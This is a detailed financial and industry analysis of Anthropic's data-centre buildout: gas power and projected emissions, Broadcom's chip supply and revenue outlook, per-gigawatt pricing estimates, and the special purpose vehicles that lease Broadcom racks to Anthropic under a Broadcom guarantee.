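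Anthropic mainly bought OnePWR's place in the queue for gas turbine generators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the wait at six years, so an order placed in late 2026 would arrive around 2032. Anthropic should get OnePWR's generators within two years, which would be up to four years after OnePWR ordered them. Some may therefore not arrive until the second half of 2028, and Anthropic would still have to install them.

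The generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with roughly $35 billion for the chips in the June vehicle, so paying extra to get power sooner makes sense. Wholesale power typically costs about $50 per megawatt-hour. Parekh cites the energy analyst Hans Royal's estimate that a commercial AI data centre could have paid $5,631 in the third quarter of 2026 and still earned a return.

At River Bend's ratio of site power to usable computing, 1.7 gigawatts would support about 1.3 gigawatts of computing, and less if some generators serve as spares. Nobody has reported where Anthropic will put the generators. Anthropic told investors that it expected more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in areas that allow on-site generation, so it could still face delays in getting fuel even if it owns generators.

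### Gas, coal and emissions in 2028

Better Data Center Project estimated that Anthropic's contracted US data centres would get about 87% of their power from gas and 11% from coal in 2028. On-site gas plants would supply 2.5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the contracted power. Simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of this on-site capacity. They release more pollution per unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants, which use their waste heat to generate more power.

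For sites on the grid, the group looked at marginal generators, the power stations that would run more because of Anthropic's added demand. In the short term these are mostly gas and coal plants, whose operators can raise output. Wind and solar farms generally already produce as much as the weather allows. The group found commitments by Anthropic to new renewable capacity only in Norway and Canada, so it credited the company with no renewable power from the US grid.

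The group's middle estimate for emissions in 2028 is 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, within a range of 17 million to 38 million. The group estimates emissions of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour, or about 0.48 tonnes, which is at least a third above the US grid average. At that rate, 32 million tonnes corresponds to about 67 million megawatt-hours a year, a constant draw of 7.6 gigawatts. The ends of the range correspond to about 4 and 9 gigawatts. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how much power Anthropic will use, which depends on cooling and on how heavily the chips are used.

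The estimate also assumes that the capacity at these sites will be running in 2028, so construction delays would lower that year's emissions. Capacity that has no site yet could raise them. The estimate depends on the choice of marginal generators as well, because a calculation using each grid's average mix would include more nuclear and renewable power.

That choice weakens one of the group's comparisons. The group says Anthropic's emissions could exceed the combined 2025 figure for Google, Microsoft and Meta, about 33 million tonnes, but only the upper part of its range is above that figure. The three companies' figures are also "location-based", which normally means they use grid averages, so the comparison mixes two methods. The broader finding, that gas will supply most of the power in 2028, is more secure because little else could start generating at this scale in time.

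### Wafers, substrates and memory

On 2 September, Tan said Broadcom had secured the supply for its AI revenue outlook of $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript. He also said demand exceeded the 2027 figure and that Broadcom would "work to improve supply", so his statement does not guarantee parts for all of the five and 10 gigawatts he described for Anthropic.

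Tan named three inputs that affect how much Broadcom can ship: leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the chips; substrates, the layered bases that connect a chip to its circuit board; and high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Almost all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Broadcom can't quickly replace its suppliers of any of the three inputs, and its competitors buy from many of the same companies.

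Broadcom is trying to ease the shortage of substrates with its own plant in Singapore, which is due to start in fiscal 2027. Tan said the plant would address "a key part of our supply bottlenecks", but did not say how much of the 2028 outlook depends on it. Thuener expected Broadcom's capital spending to rise from $532 million in the third fiscal quarter to $1.4 billion in the fourth as it invested in semiconductor capacity. Broadcom still has to get wafers and memory from other companies, and Tan gave no details of those contracts.

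Anthropic also has to share supply with Google. In the quarter ended August 2026, Broadcom began shipping Google TPU version 8i, the chip that Anthropic is due to deploy in 2027. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out on the call that Google says it is short of supply. If Broadcom can't make enough of these chips for both customers, one of them will have to wait.

Tan seemed more worried about late data centres, but did not say how much of the 30 gigawatts forecast for all customers over the two years is left out of the revenue outlook. Bernstein's Rasgon had calculated revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt by dividing the outlook by all 30 gigawatts. If the true figure were, hypothetically, $14 billion, the outlook would cover only about 25 gigawatts, and Anthropic's half would be about 12 gigawatts instead of 15.

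Tan has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but also sees customers' plans that outsiders do not. Tan said the 2028 outlook accounted for which data-centre sites customers would have ready. Broadcom can probably obtain most of the parts, but the installation dates are much less certain.

### How much has a site and a power source?

Better Data Center Project identified a likely power source for the 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of capacity that it had tied to specific sites. Those sites would provide 59% to 96% of the roughly 10 gigawatts that Anthropic reportedly expects to have from all suppliers by the end of 2027. They would provide at most about two-thirds, and possibly less than 40%, of the more than 15 gigawatts forecast for the end of 2028.

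The share is far lower for Broadcom's chips. River Bend and the June vehicle's gigawatt total about 1.2 gigawatts, and they may overlap, since some of the June chips are reportedly going to Louisiana. That is about a fifth of the six gigawatts Broadcom expects to have supplied by the end of fiscal 2027, and less than a tenth of the 16 gigawatts for 2028. Even if the Kentucky, West Virginia and Nova Scotia sites all use TPUs, the total would be about 2.2 gigawatts.

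These figures understate what exists, because Google doesn't list which of its own data centres serve Anthropic and developers often keep a tenant's name secret until late in a project. But a very large amount of capacity still needs a site. The 10 gigawatts planned for 2028 would fill about 40 campuses the size of River Bend's first phase.

River Bend's first hall is planned to open about 17 months after its tenant was announced. At that pace, Anthropic would have to sign for similar sites by about the middle of 2027 to use them before the end of 2028. A site that won local approval only in December 2026 would open in spring 2029 if it took as long after approval as River Bend. Most of the 2028 capacity will therefore have to be built where a developer already has land and power, which helps explain why Anthropic signs so many deals with former bitcoin miners.

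Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it uses so many suppliers. Having many suppliers helps if one site is late, but less if every developer is waiting for the same electrical transformers.

### What a six-month delay would do

A six-month delay would not be surprising, since River Bend has already had one. The table shows how such a delay would change the main dates, assuming that capacity grows evenly through each year.

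| Milestone | As planned | Six months late |
|---|---|---|
| First hall at River Bend | Second quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| About 10 GW in total for Anthropic | End of 2027 | Middle of 2028 |
| Anthropic's total at the end of 2028 | Over 15 GW | About 12 GW or more |
| Broadcom chips running for Anthropic in early November 2028 | 16 GW | About 11 GW |
| All 16 GW of Broadcom chips running | Early November 2028 | May 2029 |

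Anthropic would still pass 10 gigawatts during 2028, but it would have much less capacity than planned at the end of 2027. The first stages in Kentucky and Nova Scotia are due in the second half of 2027, so the same delay would push them into 2028.

Short delays are also expensive. Parekh estimates that opening River Bend one month early could bring Anthropic at least $1.3 billion in extra revenue, if it used all the capacity to serve customers. On the same assumption, a six-month delay would cost about $7.8 billion in revenue, not counting any rent on idle chips. The Information reported in October that Anthropic was pressing its partners to speed up.

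## Why is Anthropic expected to be Broadcom's largest customer in 2027?

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on the September 2026 call that Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and would keep that position in 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript. His reason is that he expects Anthropic to deploy five gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, about half of what all of Broadcom's XPU customers plan for that year.

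Tan's claim covers only customers for XPUs, which produced about 41% of Broadcom's revenue in the quarter that ended on 2 August. Broadcom (2026) reported total revenue of $29.6 billion for that quarter. AI chips of all kinds brought in $16.7 billion, and XPUs made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion. Broadcom also sells networking chips for AI data centres, other chips for broadband, storage and wireless devices, and business software such as VMware.

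Some press reports dropped the qualification. *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026), an Austrian news agency report published by trend, calls Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer and presents this as a result of the $42 billion loan. The Reuters article that KSL published, however, says Anthropic could become the largest customer in Broadcom's "chip design business", which is close to what Tan said.

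The broader claim may still prove true. Broadcom expected $8.7 billion of software revenue in its fourth quarter, or about $35 billion a year from all its software customers. Its non-AI chips bring in about half as much. No single customer outside AI is likely to spend as much as Anthropic, so the only serious rival for first place is Google, which buys both TPUs and networking chips. But Broadcom has not made this claim, and its accounts may not show Anthropic as the buyer, because special purpose vehicles buy much of the hardware and lease it to Anthropic.

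### How the account grew

Anthropic became one of Broadcom's main customers in about a year. In September 2025, Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer. Tan identified the customer in December as Anthropic, though many people had guessed OpenAI. He said Anthropic had ordered racks of Ironwood TPUs and had since placed another order worth $11 billion. A rack is a cabinet of chips that the supplier has already mounted, wired together and fitted with power and cooling.

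TrendForce, which relayed these reports, put Broadcom's order backlog at $73 billion, due to ship over 18 months. Anthropic's two orders equaled 29% of that. Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's finance chief, warned that profit margins could fall as AI products became a larger part of sales.

The April 2026 agreement added about 3.5 gigawatts of compute starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom separately committed to design and supply Google's future TPUs through 2031. According to the same article, the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would receive $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027.

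In the quarter that included the April agreement, Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders from all customers, nearly three times its AI revenue for the quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Tan issued his larger forecasts for 2027 and 2028 in September.

Part of this growth probably reflects a change in who places the orders. Google is Broadcom's customer for the TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google's cloud, but demand for the TPUs that Anthropic leases for its own data centres counts as Anthropic's. Tan expects this shift to continue. He told analysts that Anthropic and OpenAI use other companies' cloud services for now but want to run their own data centres as soon as they can.

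### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Broadcom has six XPU customers, and Tan discussed four of them in detail.

| Customer | Chips | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ironwood, then TPU version 8i | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| Google | Ironwood, version 8i and later TPUs | High-volume shipments | Tens of billions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, then its successor | First shipments | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
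| Meta | Three generations of MTIA | First production shipments of a new chip | Part of 3 GW in total | Rest of the 3 GW |

Tan gave no gigawatt figure for Google, but his other statements set a rough upper limit. Rasgon counted about 10 gigawatts for all customers in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 6.3 of those, which leaves less than four for Google, Meta and two smaller customers. For 2028, Tan expects OpenAI to be the second-largest XPU customer with a little over five gigawatts, so Google should be below that.

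Google's position is surprising because it has worked on TPUs with Broadcom for about ten years. When Arya of Bank of America asked why Google was not buying more, Tan did not answer directly and instead talked about helping Anthropic and OpenAI find financing.

One likely reason is that Google has a second supplier, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. MediaTek is working on TPU version 8t, while Broadcom makes version 8i. Tan said Broadcom was already shipping its chip and that MediaTek had started earlier but had not yet shipped. If Google gives more of its future work to MediaTek, Broadcom will need other buyers to keep growing. Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks* contrasts the risk from Google with a $40 billion opportunity that Macquarie saw in Anthropic.

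Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also expected to narrow, from nearly four times as many gigawatts in 2027 to less than twice as many in 2028, according to Tan's figures.

### Broadcom's revenue outlook

Broadcom expects revenue from AI chips, including both XPUs and networking chips, of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. It said the 2026 figure would be 186% higher than in fiscal 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at about $20 billion. If the forecast holds, AI revenue will grow more than elevenfold from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2028.

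In June 2026, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $56 billion for fiscal 2026 and more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027. The 2027 outlook has since risen to $115 billion, which would not require a sudden jump in sales. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, or about $87 billion a year at that rate, and would need to sell about a third more to reach $115 billion.

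Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so its fiscal 2027 began in early November 2026, and chips it ships in the last two months of calendar 2027 will count towards fiscal 2028.

The September figures were still the latest as of 5 December 2026. Broadcom will publish its fourth-quarter and full-year results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). Those results will show whether it reached $58 billion, but they may not change the later numbers, because finance chief Amie Thuener said Broadcom did not intend to update the longer outlook every quarter.

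### Is Anthropic's share really a third?

trend reported that Anthropic would contribute about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. A third of $115 billion is about $38 billion. Divided among five gigawatts, that comes to $7.7 billion per gigawatt.

Anthropic appears to be paying far more than that in 2026. It placed two orders in 2025 totaling $21 billion, and Broadcom is deploying one gigawatt for it in 2026. Nobody has confirmed that the orders cover exactly that gigawatt, but Mizuho's estimate of $21 billion for 2026 is consistent with it. At the same price, five gigawatts would cost $105 billion. That would be nearly all of Broadcom's AI revenue for 2027, with only $10 billion coming from Google, OpenAI, Meta and all other customers.

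Analysts asked about the price per gigawatt twice on the September call, and Tan's answers are hard to reconcile. Rasgon contrasted his figure of $11 billion to $12 billion with the roughly $40 billion that competitors had suggested. Tan did not correct the lower figure and said it supported his point that XPUs cost less than half as much as general-purpose graphics processors. Later, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with new generations of chips. Tan said Broadcom was seeing $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and expected it to stay at that level.

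| Basis for the price | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue from 5 GW | Share of the $115 billion outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported one-third share | $7.7 billion | $38 billion | 33% |
| Rasgon's calculation | $11–12 billion | $55–60 billion | 48–52% |
| 2025 orders, matched with 1 GW in 2026 | $21 billion | $105 billion | 91% |
| Tan's range | $20–30 billion | $100–150 billion | 87–130% |

If Broadcom ships all five gigawatts in fiscal 2027, the top of Tan's range can't be right, because Anthropic alone would have to pay more than Broadcom expects from all its AI customers combined.

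The difference between calendar and fiscal years is too small to explain the gap. Suppose Tan's gigawatt figures were for calendar years, and Broadcom delivered one gigawatt evenly over 2026 and five evenly over 2027. About 4.3 gigawatts would then fall in fiscal 2027 and, at $21 billion each, would still bring in about $91 billion.

Tan himself attributed the gap between the revenue outlook and the gigawatt figures to shipment timing, since the outlook allows for late data centres and the gigawatt figures do not. At $21 billion per gigawatt, $115 billion would pay for about 5.5 gigawatts across all customers in 2027, compared with the 10 that Rasgon counted. The $230 billion for 2028 would pay for about 11, compared with 20.

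Tan expected shipments over the two years to be "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts, but this calculation gives only about 16. Delay can explain part of the gap, but it would have to be much worse than Tan suggested to explain all of it.

Anthropic's first order was for racks, which contain many parts that Broadcom buys from other companies, but Tan described the 2027 outlook as "$115 billion of chips". If other companies assemble more of the racks from 2027, Broadcom will receive less for each gigawatt, even if Anthropic's total cost stays the same. That could conceivably lower the figure from $21 billion to Rasgon's $11 billion or $12 billion. However, Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion was for Broadcom's own products, and he expected it to hold in future generations. It is unclear from the call how many racks Broadcom will sell.

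Anthropic is due to move from Ironwood to TPU version 8i in 2027, but the new chips are unlikely to lower the price per gigawatt by the 63% needed to reach $7.7 billion. Tan said newer chips cost more each but also draw more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt and the total price changes little. Version 8i also has more memory than Ironwood, which should make it more expensive to build.

Of these explanations, shipment timing has the best support, and a move from racks to chips may account for some of the rest. The one-third share is the weakest number in the calculation, and trend gave no source for it. The Reuters article published by KSL on the same day states that the $42 billion loan could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease commitment. The news agency may have confused the two shares.

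Another possible origin is an analyst estimate from Mizuho of $42 billion for 2027, which is 37% of the current $115 billion outlook. But Mizuho made that estimate when the April agreement stood at about 3.5 gigawatts, which works out to $12 billion per gigawatt. Five gigawatts at that price would bring in $60 billion, just over half of the outlook.

A one-third share in 2027 also looks low compared with 2026. If Broadcom recorded all $21 billion of Anthropic's orders in fiscal 2026, Anthropic would account for 36% of Broadcom's AI revenue that year. Its share would then fall slightly in 2027, the same year that it overtook Google and took five times as many gigawatts.

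Broadcom has probably not recorded all $21 billion of Anthropic's orders as XPU revenue in fiscal 2026. If XPUs made up 73% of AI revenue all year, as they did in the third quarter, they brought in about $42 billion. Anthropic's orders would be half of that, so no other customer could be larger. Yet Tan expects Anthropic to become the largest customer only in 2027. Some of the $21 billion may therefore count as networking revenue or fall in fiscal 2027. Broadcom was still speeding up Ironwood deliveries to Anthropic in the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

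The $7.7 billion price per gigawatt also looks too low when compared with the $63 billion October vehicle. At that price, the vehicle would pay for more than eight gigawatts, well above the five planned for 2027. At $21 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for three. Deliveries under the vehicle may continue into fiscal 2028, however, which would weaken this comparison.

A better estimate is that Anthropic will provide between a third and a half of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2027, or about $38 billion to $58 billion. The upper figure applies if Anthropic's share of revenue matches its share of the planned gigawatts. At $21 billion per gigawatt, that amount would pay for about 2.7 gigawatts, not five. Anthropic's total capacity is expected to grow by 4.5 to five gigawatts in 2027, so Amazon and AMD could supply part of that increase.

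### What Broadcom would lose

Broadcom's other businesses bring in about $13 billion a quarter. If they stay at that level, its total revenue in fiscal 2027 will be about $167 billion, and Anthropic will account for 23% to 34% of it. If Anthropic took only half of what Broadcom expects, Broadcom would lose $19 billion to $29 billion of revenue.

Broadcom's semiconductor division had a gross margin of about 67% in the third quarter, so $19 billion of average sales would produce nearly $13 billion of gross profit. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because XPUs contain a lot of expensive memory and earn lower margins than many of Broadcom's other chips.

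Broadcom could probably replace some lost orders in 2027. Google uses the same version 8i chip and says it cannot get enough supply, and Tan said demand was already higher than the $115 billion outlook. OpenAI and Meta would help less in the short term because they use their own chip designs. But they compete for the same wafers and memory, so Broadcom could shift some materials to them for later production.

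Broadcom would find it much harder to absorb a cut by Anthropic in 2028. Anthropic accounts for about half of the gigawatts that Broadcom's customers want that year. If revenue followed the same split, Anthropic would pay Broadcom about $115 billion, as much as Broadcom expects from all AI customers in 2027. OpenAI would have to take about three times its planned amount to replace 10 gigawatts.

Broadcom is also building capacity in advance. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its semiconductor business, said it was more than tripling its production of lasers for optical data links year over year and would expand further over the following two years. The added factories would still cost money if orders fell. If Anthropic ran into difficulties, Broadcom could lose sales and also have to pay lenders under its guarantees on leased chips.

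Robert Leitao, managing partner of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. Tan, by contrast, said he was glad to have only six customers because there were so many supply problems to coordinate.

### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic relies on Broadcom for a similarly large share of its needs. If all six gigawatts due by the end of fiscal 2027 were running, they would be about 60% of the 10 gigawatts Anthropic reportedly expects from all suppliers by the end of that year. If Broadcom delivered only 2.7 gigawatts in fiscal 2027, the share would be about 37%.

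Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect its ability to get enough computing, KSL reported. At Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, a 10% price increase on five gigawatts would cost an extra $10 billion to $15 billion. Fixed-price contracts would protect Anthropic from some of that increase, but most of the capacity Broadcom expects to deliver in 2028 does not yet appear to be leased.

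Late chips could cost Anthropic even more. Tan said each gigawatt could earn an AI company $30 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, a six-month delay to one gigawatt would cost Anthropic about $15 billion in sales. Parekh's estimate for the River Bend campus implies a loss about twice as large. Tan has a reason to give a high number, since it makes Broadcom's chips look like a good investment, but even at half his figure, the delay would cost about $7.5 billion in sales.

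Anthropic can move some work to its Amazon and Nvidia chips, and says it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. This flexibility gives Anthropic some bargaining power over future orders but would help less in a sudden shortage. Other suppliers have already promised much of their output, and a data centre designed for one type of rack may need changes to hold another. Graphics processors would also cost about twice as much if Tan's comparison is right.

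Replacing Broadcom as the maker of TPUs would take even longer. Google owns the architecture and would have to agree to any change, and a new partner would need time to turn the design into a working chip. MediaTek's version 8t may eventually give Anthropic another source, but Google also needs those chips.

Broadcom also supplies Google and OpenAI, so in a shortage it would have to choose between Anthropic and Anthropic's competitors. Broadcom's financial support for Anthropic gives it a reason to deliver on time, because Anthropic needs working chips to earn the money to pay its rent. But Broadcom has set up its financing platform for OpenAI as well, so it may soon have the same reason to put OpenAI's chips first.

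## Who buys the chips that Anthropic leases?

Two special purpose vehicles (SPVs) buy the chips with borrowed money. Each pays Broadcom for the hardware, rents it to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the shortfall, up to $29 billion for the $35 billion June vehicle and about $43.5 billion for the $63 billion October vehicle. The lenders bear the rest of the risk.

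### How the money moves

Broadcom described the June arrangement in its quarterly report for the period to 3 May 2026. It had found an "investor partner" to take over agreements to buy AI racks, along with the leases under which a customer would use them. Broadcom named neither party, but it dated the arrangement 8 June, the day before it announced the vehicle with Apollo and Blackstone. So the order and the tenant were in place before the SPV took over as buyer. The money then moves as follows:

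1. Investors and banks commit to lend to the SPV, which draws the money in stages as racks become ready.
2. The SPV pays Broadcom for the racks, and they go to a data centre that Anthropic uses.
3. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, for five years in the case of the June vehicle.
4. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic defaults, someone else must take over the lease or the racks must go up for sale. Broadcom then makes up part of any shortfall.

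Suppose, using invented numbers, that an SPV borrows $10 billion at 8% interest to buy racks, and Anthropic pays rent at the end of each year for five years. Rent of about $2.5 billion a year would repay the loan with interest. In the first year, $0.8 billion of the rent would cover interest and $1.7 billion would reduce the debt. After two years the SPV would still owe about $6.5 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying then, the lenders would need either the racks to be worth at least that much or Broadcom's support.

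Some of the money that an SPV raises may not go to Broadcom. At Tan's price of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, $35 billion would buy between 1.2 and 1.75 gigawatts, which is consistent with the "more than 1 gigawatt" that Broadcom announced in June. But if the capacity is very close to one gigawatt, the SPV must be spending several billion dollars on other things, such as fees, other suppliers' equipment or interest due before the rent begins.

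### Why Broadcom needs a buyer who pays at once

Broadcom could keep the racks and lease them to Anthropic itself, but it would then collect the price over five years while having to pay its own suppliers much sooner. As of 3 May 2026, Broadcom had binding commitments to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, to supply all its customers. About $55 billion of this falls due in fiscal 2027 and $73 billion in fiscal 2028, whereas rent on a rack delivered in 2027 would keep arriving until 2032.

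Broadcom already gets cash early by selling some customers' unpaid bills to financial institutions. It sold $2.35 billion of them in the first half of fiscal 2026. The SPVs similarly let Broadcom get cash before Anthropic pays its rent, on a far larger scale. An institution that buys a bill bears the loss if the customer doesn't pay, but under the SPV arrangement Broadcom keeps much of the risk that Anthropic won't pay.

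The SPVs also keep the debt off Broadcom's balance sheet. Broadcom owed $66.7 billion on its own bonds and loans on 3 May. If it had borrowed the $98 billion itself, its debt would have risen to about $165 billion.

### When Broadcom records the sale

Under US accounting rules, a seller normally records revenue when the buyer gains control of the goods, which for hardware is usually around delivery. Broadcom should therefore be able to record revenue from a rack when the SPV takes control of it, even though Anthropic will pay rent on it over five years. This fits Tan's outlook for fiscal 2027 and 2028, which depends on when Broadcom ships the hardware.

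A company that guarantees someone else's payments as part of a sale, as Broadcom does here, generally has to record a liability for the guarantee's estimated value. It treats part of the sale price as payment for the guarantee, which lowers the revenue from the sale at first. The liability can be much smaller than the maximum payout because it reflects how likely Broadcom is to pay. If Broadcom kept effective control of the racks, for instance through a right to buy them back, it might not be able to record a sale.

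Anthropic may be hard to find among Broadcom's direct customers. A single distributor accounted for 42% of Broadcom's revenue in the quarter to 3 May. Broadcom also estimates that its five largest end customers, counting sales through all channels, accounted for about 45% of revenue. Anthropic should count towards that 45% even when an SPV or a distributor is the direct buyer, but Broadcom does not name the five customers.

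### How the lease appears in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has to show the lease in its accounts even though it doesn't own the racks or owe the SPV's debt. When the racks are ready for use, US rules require a tenant to record a liability for the present value of the rent it has yet to pay, and an asset for its right to use the equipment. In the example above, Anthropic would record about $10 billion of each on the first day, so the lease would add to its reported obligations much as a loan would.

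Until the racks are ready, Anthropic only has to describe the lease in the notes to its accounts. In those notes, Global Data Center Hub found about $321.4 billion of leases, for buildings as well as chips, that had not yet started at the end of June. Deliveries under the October vehicle begin in 2027, so the leases under it were not yet on Anthropic's balance sheet when the company filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026.

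The type of lease affects how the cost appears in Anthropic's profit figures. If it is an operating lease, Anthropic reports the same cost every year, about $2.5 billion in the example. If it is a finance lease, which accounting rules treat more like a purchase with borrowed money, Anthropic reports depreciation and interest separately. The total cost would be the same, but the annual cost would start at about $2.8 billion and fall to about $2.2 billion in the fifth year. Anthropic would also report a smaller operating loss than under an operating lease, because operating loss excludes interest.

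Under one test, a lease counts as a finance lease if it lasts for most of the equipment's useful life. Technology companies commonly assume that servers last five or six years, so a five-year lease on AI racks could easily qualify. Other terms also matter, such as any right Anthropic has to buy the racks.

### The June vehicle

Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) revealed the talks on 8 May. Bloomberg's sources said the money would help Broadcom fund the development of AI chips. In the final deal, an SPV borrowed the money instead and used it to buy hardware for a specific tenant.

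The racks are for sites run by Fluidstack, the cloud company that also operates River Bend, and Broadcom expected the first to go into use from mid-2026. TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion* links this capacity to the expansion of TPU use that Anthropic announced with Google in October 2025. The June vehicle therefore paid for growth that Anthropic had already announced, so its gigawatt should not count as an addition to that plan.

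Quartz (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said the debt had three layers and Broadcom was backing the two senior ones. Subtracting the two senior layers from $35 billion leaves about $5 billion for the junior layer.

| Layer of the June debt | Size | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| A1 note (senior) | $6 billion | Yes |
| Second senior layer | About $24 billion | Yes |
| Junior layer | About $5 billion | None reported |

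Broadcom's support made the senior debt cheaper. As Dina reported, it helped the senior layers obtain investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly unlikely to default. Insurers and pension funds often have to keep most of their money in debt of this quality, so the ratings open the deal to many more lenders. Apollo and Blackstone both manage money for insurers, and Apollo owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products. Lenders to the senior layers could reasonably rely on Broadcom's finances, which were much stronger than those of Anthropic, which was losing money.

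Apollo called the deal the largest private financing ever, according to TradeInformer, and sold roughly half of the debt to other investors. Some investors it approached declined, which The Paypers attributed to the delayed-draw format, where investors commit the full amount at the start but provide it in stages. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes the money as committed, to be drawn over several years.

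A delayed draw spares the SPV from paying full interest on money for racks that haven't arrived, but it is less attractive to investors. If an investor commits $100 million at 7% and the SPV draws only $25 million in the first year, the investor earns $1.75 million in interest, perhaps with a small fee on the undrawn part, but has to keep the other $75 million available. With an ordinary loan, the investor would have earned $7 million. The investors who declined for this reason objected to the return, so their refusal is weak evidence about whether they trusted Anthropic to pay.

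### How the lease backstop works

The June press release did not mention any guarantee, but Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, focused on Broadcom's role as the "key financial backstop" for the order and called the deal risky. According to its quarterly report, Broadcom guarantees the customer's lease obligations for five years, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion.

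This backstop applies to the June vehicle. Broadcom signed it on 8 June, more than four months before the banks announced the October vehicle. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, also links the $29 billion to the earlier $35 billion deal.

The amount at risk grows as racks go into use and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic will have paid some rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive, which may be why the maximum is slightly below the roughly $30 billion of senior debt. Leases that begin in mid-2026 will end in mid-2031, and leases on later racks will end after that.

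If there is a default, Broadcom reportedly owes 85% of the outstanding amount, minus whatever the racks sell for, up to the maximum of about $29 billion. The formula is reported to be in Broadcom's September quarterly report. The percentage fits the June vehicle well, since 85% of $35 billion is $29.75 billion and the two senior layers make up about 86% of the debt.

Suppose $30 billion is outstanding when Anthropic defaults, and the racks sell for $12 billion. Eighty-five per cent of the outstanding amount is $25.5 billion, so Broadcom pays the $13.5 billion that the sale did not cover. The SPV's lenders and any other investors in it lose the remaining $4.5 billion.

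| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Other parties lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $12 billion | $13.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $25.5 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $28 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

The other investors take the first loss. Broadcom pays nothing unless the sale price falls below $25.5 billion, and then it covers the full shortfall below that amount. In the example, the loss is $18 billion and Broadcom owes $13.5 billion. Applying the 85% to the loss instead would give $15.3 billion, which is $1.8 billion too much.

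Broadcom also lists taking over the lease as a remedy. It would then pay the rent itself while it looked for someone else to use the racks, so it would not have to let them be sold at a poor price. Google, which is short of TPUs, would be an obvious candidate. Taking over the lease would help most if Anthropic failed for reasons of its own while demand for AI chips stayed high, and much less if demand fell across the industry.

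### The October vehicle

Broadcom began looking for a larger sum within about ten weeks of the June deal. In August, Dina, again drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a package for Anthropic and other companies that could reach $100 billion, with a senior part of $60 billion to $70 billion and a junior part of roughly $30 billion. On 2 October, The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) still described a deal for more than one company. On 26 October, the lenders announced a $63 billion vehicle for Anthropic alone.

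The three banks arranging the first-lien debt may not hold it for long, because arrangers usually sell much of a loan this large to other investors. Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the first lien was about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to KSL. That leaves about $19.5 billion for the second lien.

Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley describe Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the second lien. The phrase suggests there may be a further portion that no one has yet promised to provide, so Blackstone's share could be less than $19.5 billion. Apollo, which led the June financing and was in talks about this one in August, is not among the four lead partners.

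The two vehicles divide the risk differently.

| | June vehicle | October vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Debt with Broadcom's support | Up to $29 billion (83%) | About $43.5 billion (69%) |
| Debt without it | About $6 billion (17%) | About $19.5 billion (31%) |
| Capacity | More than 1 GW | Not announced |
| First hardware | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

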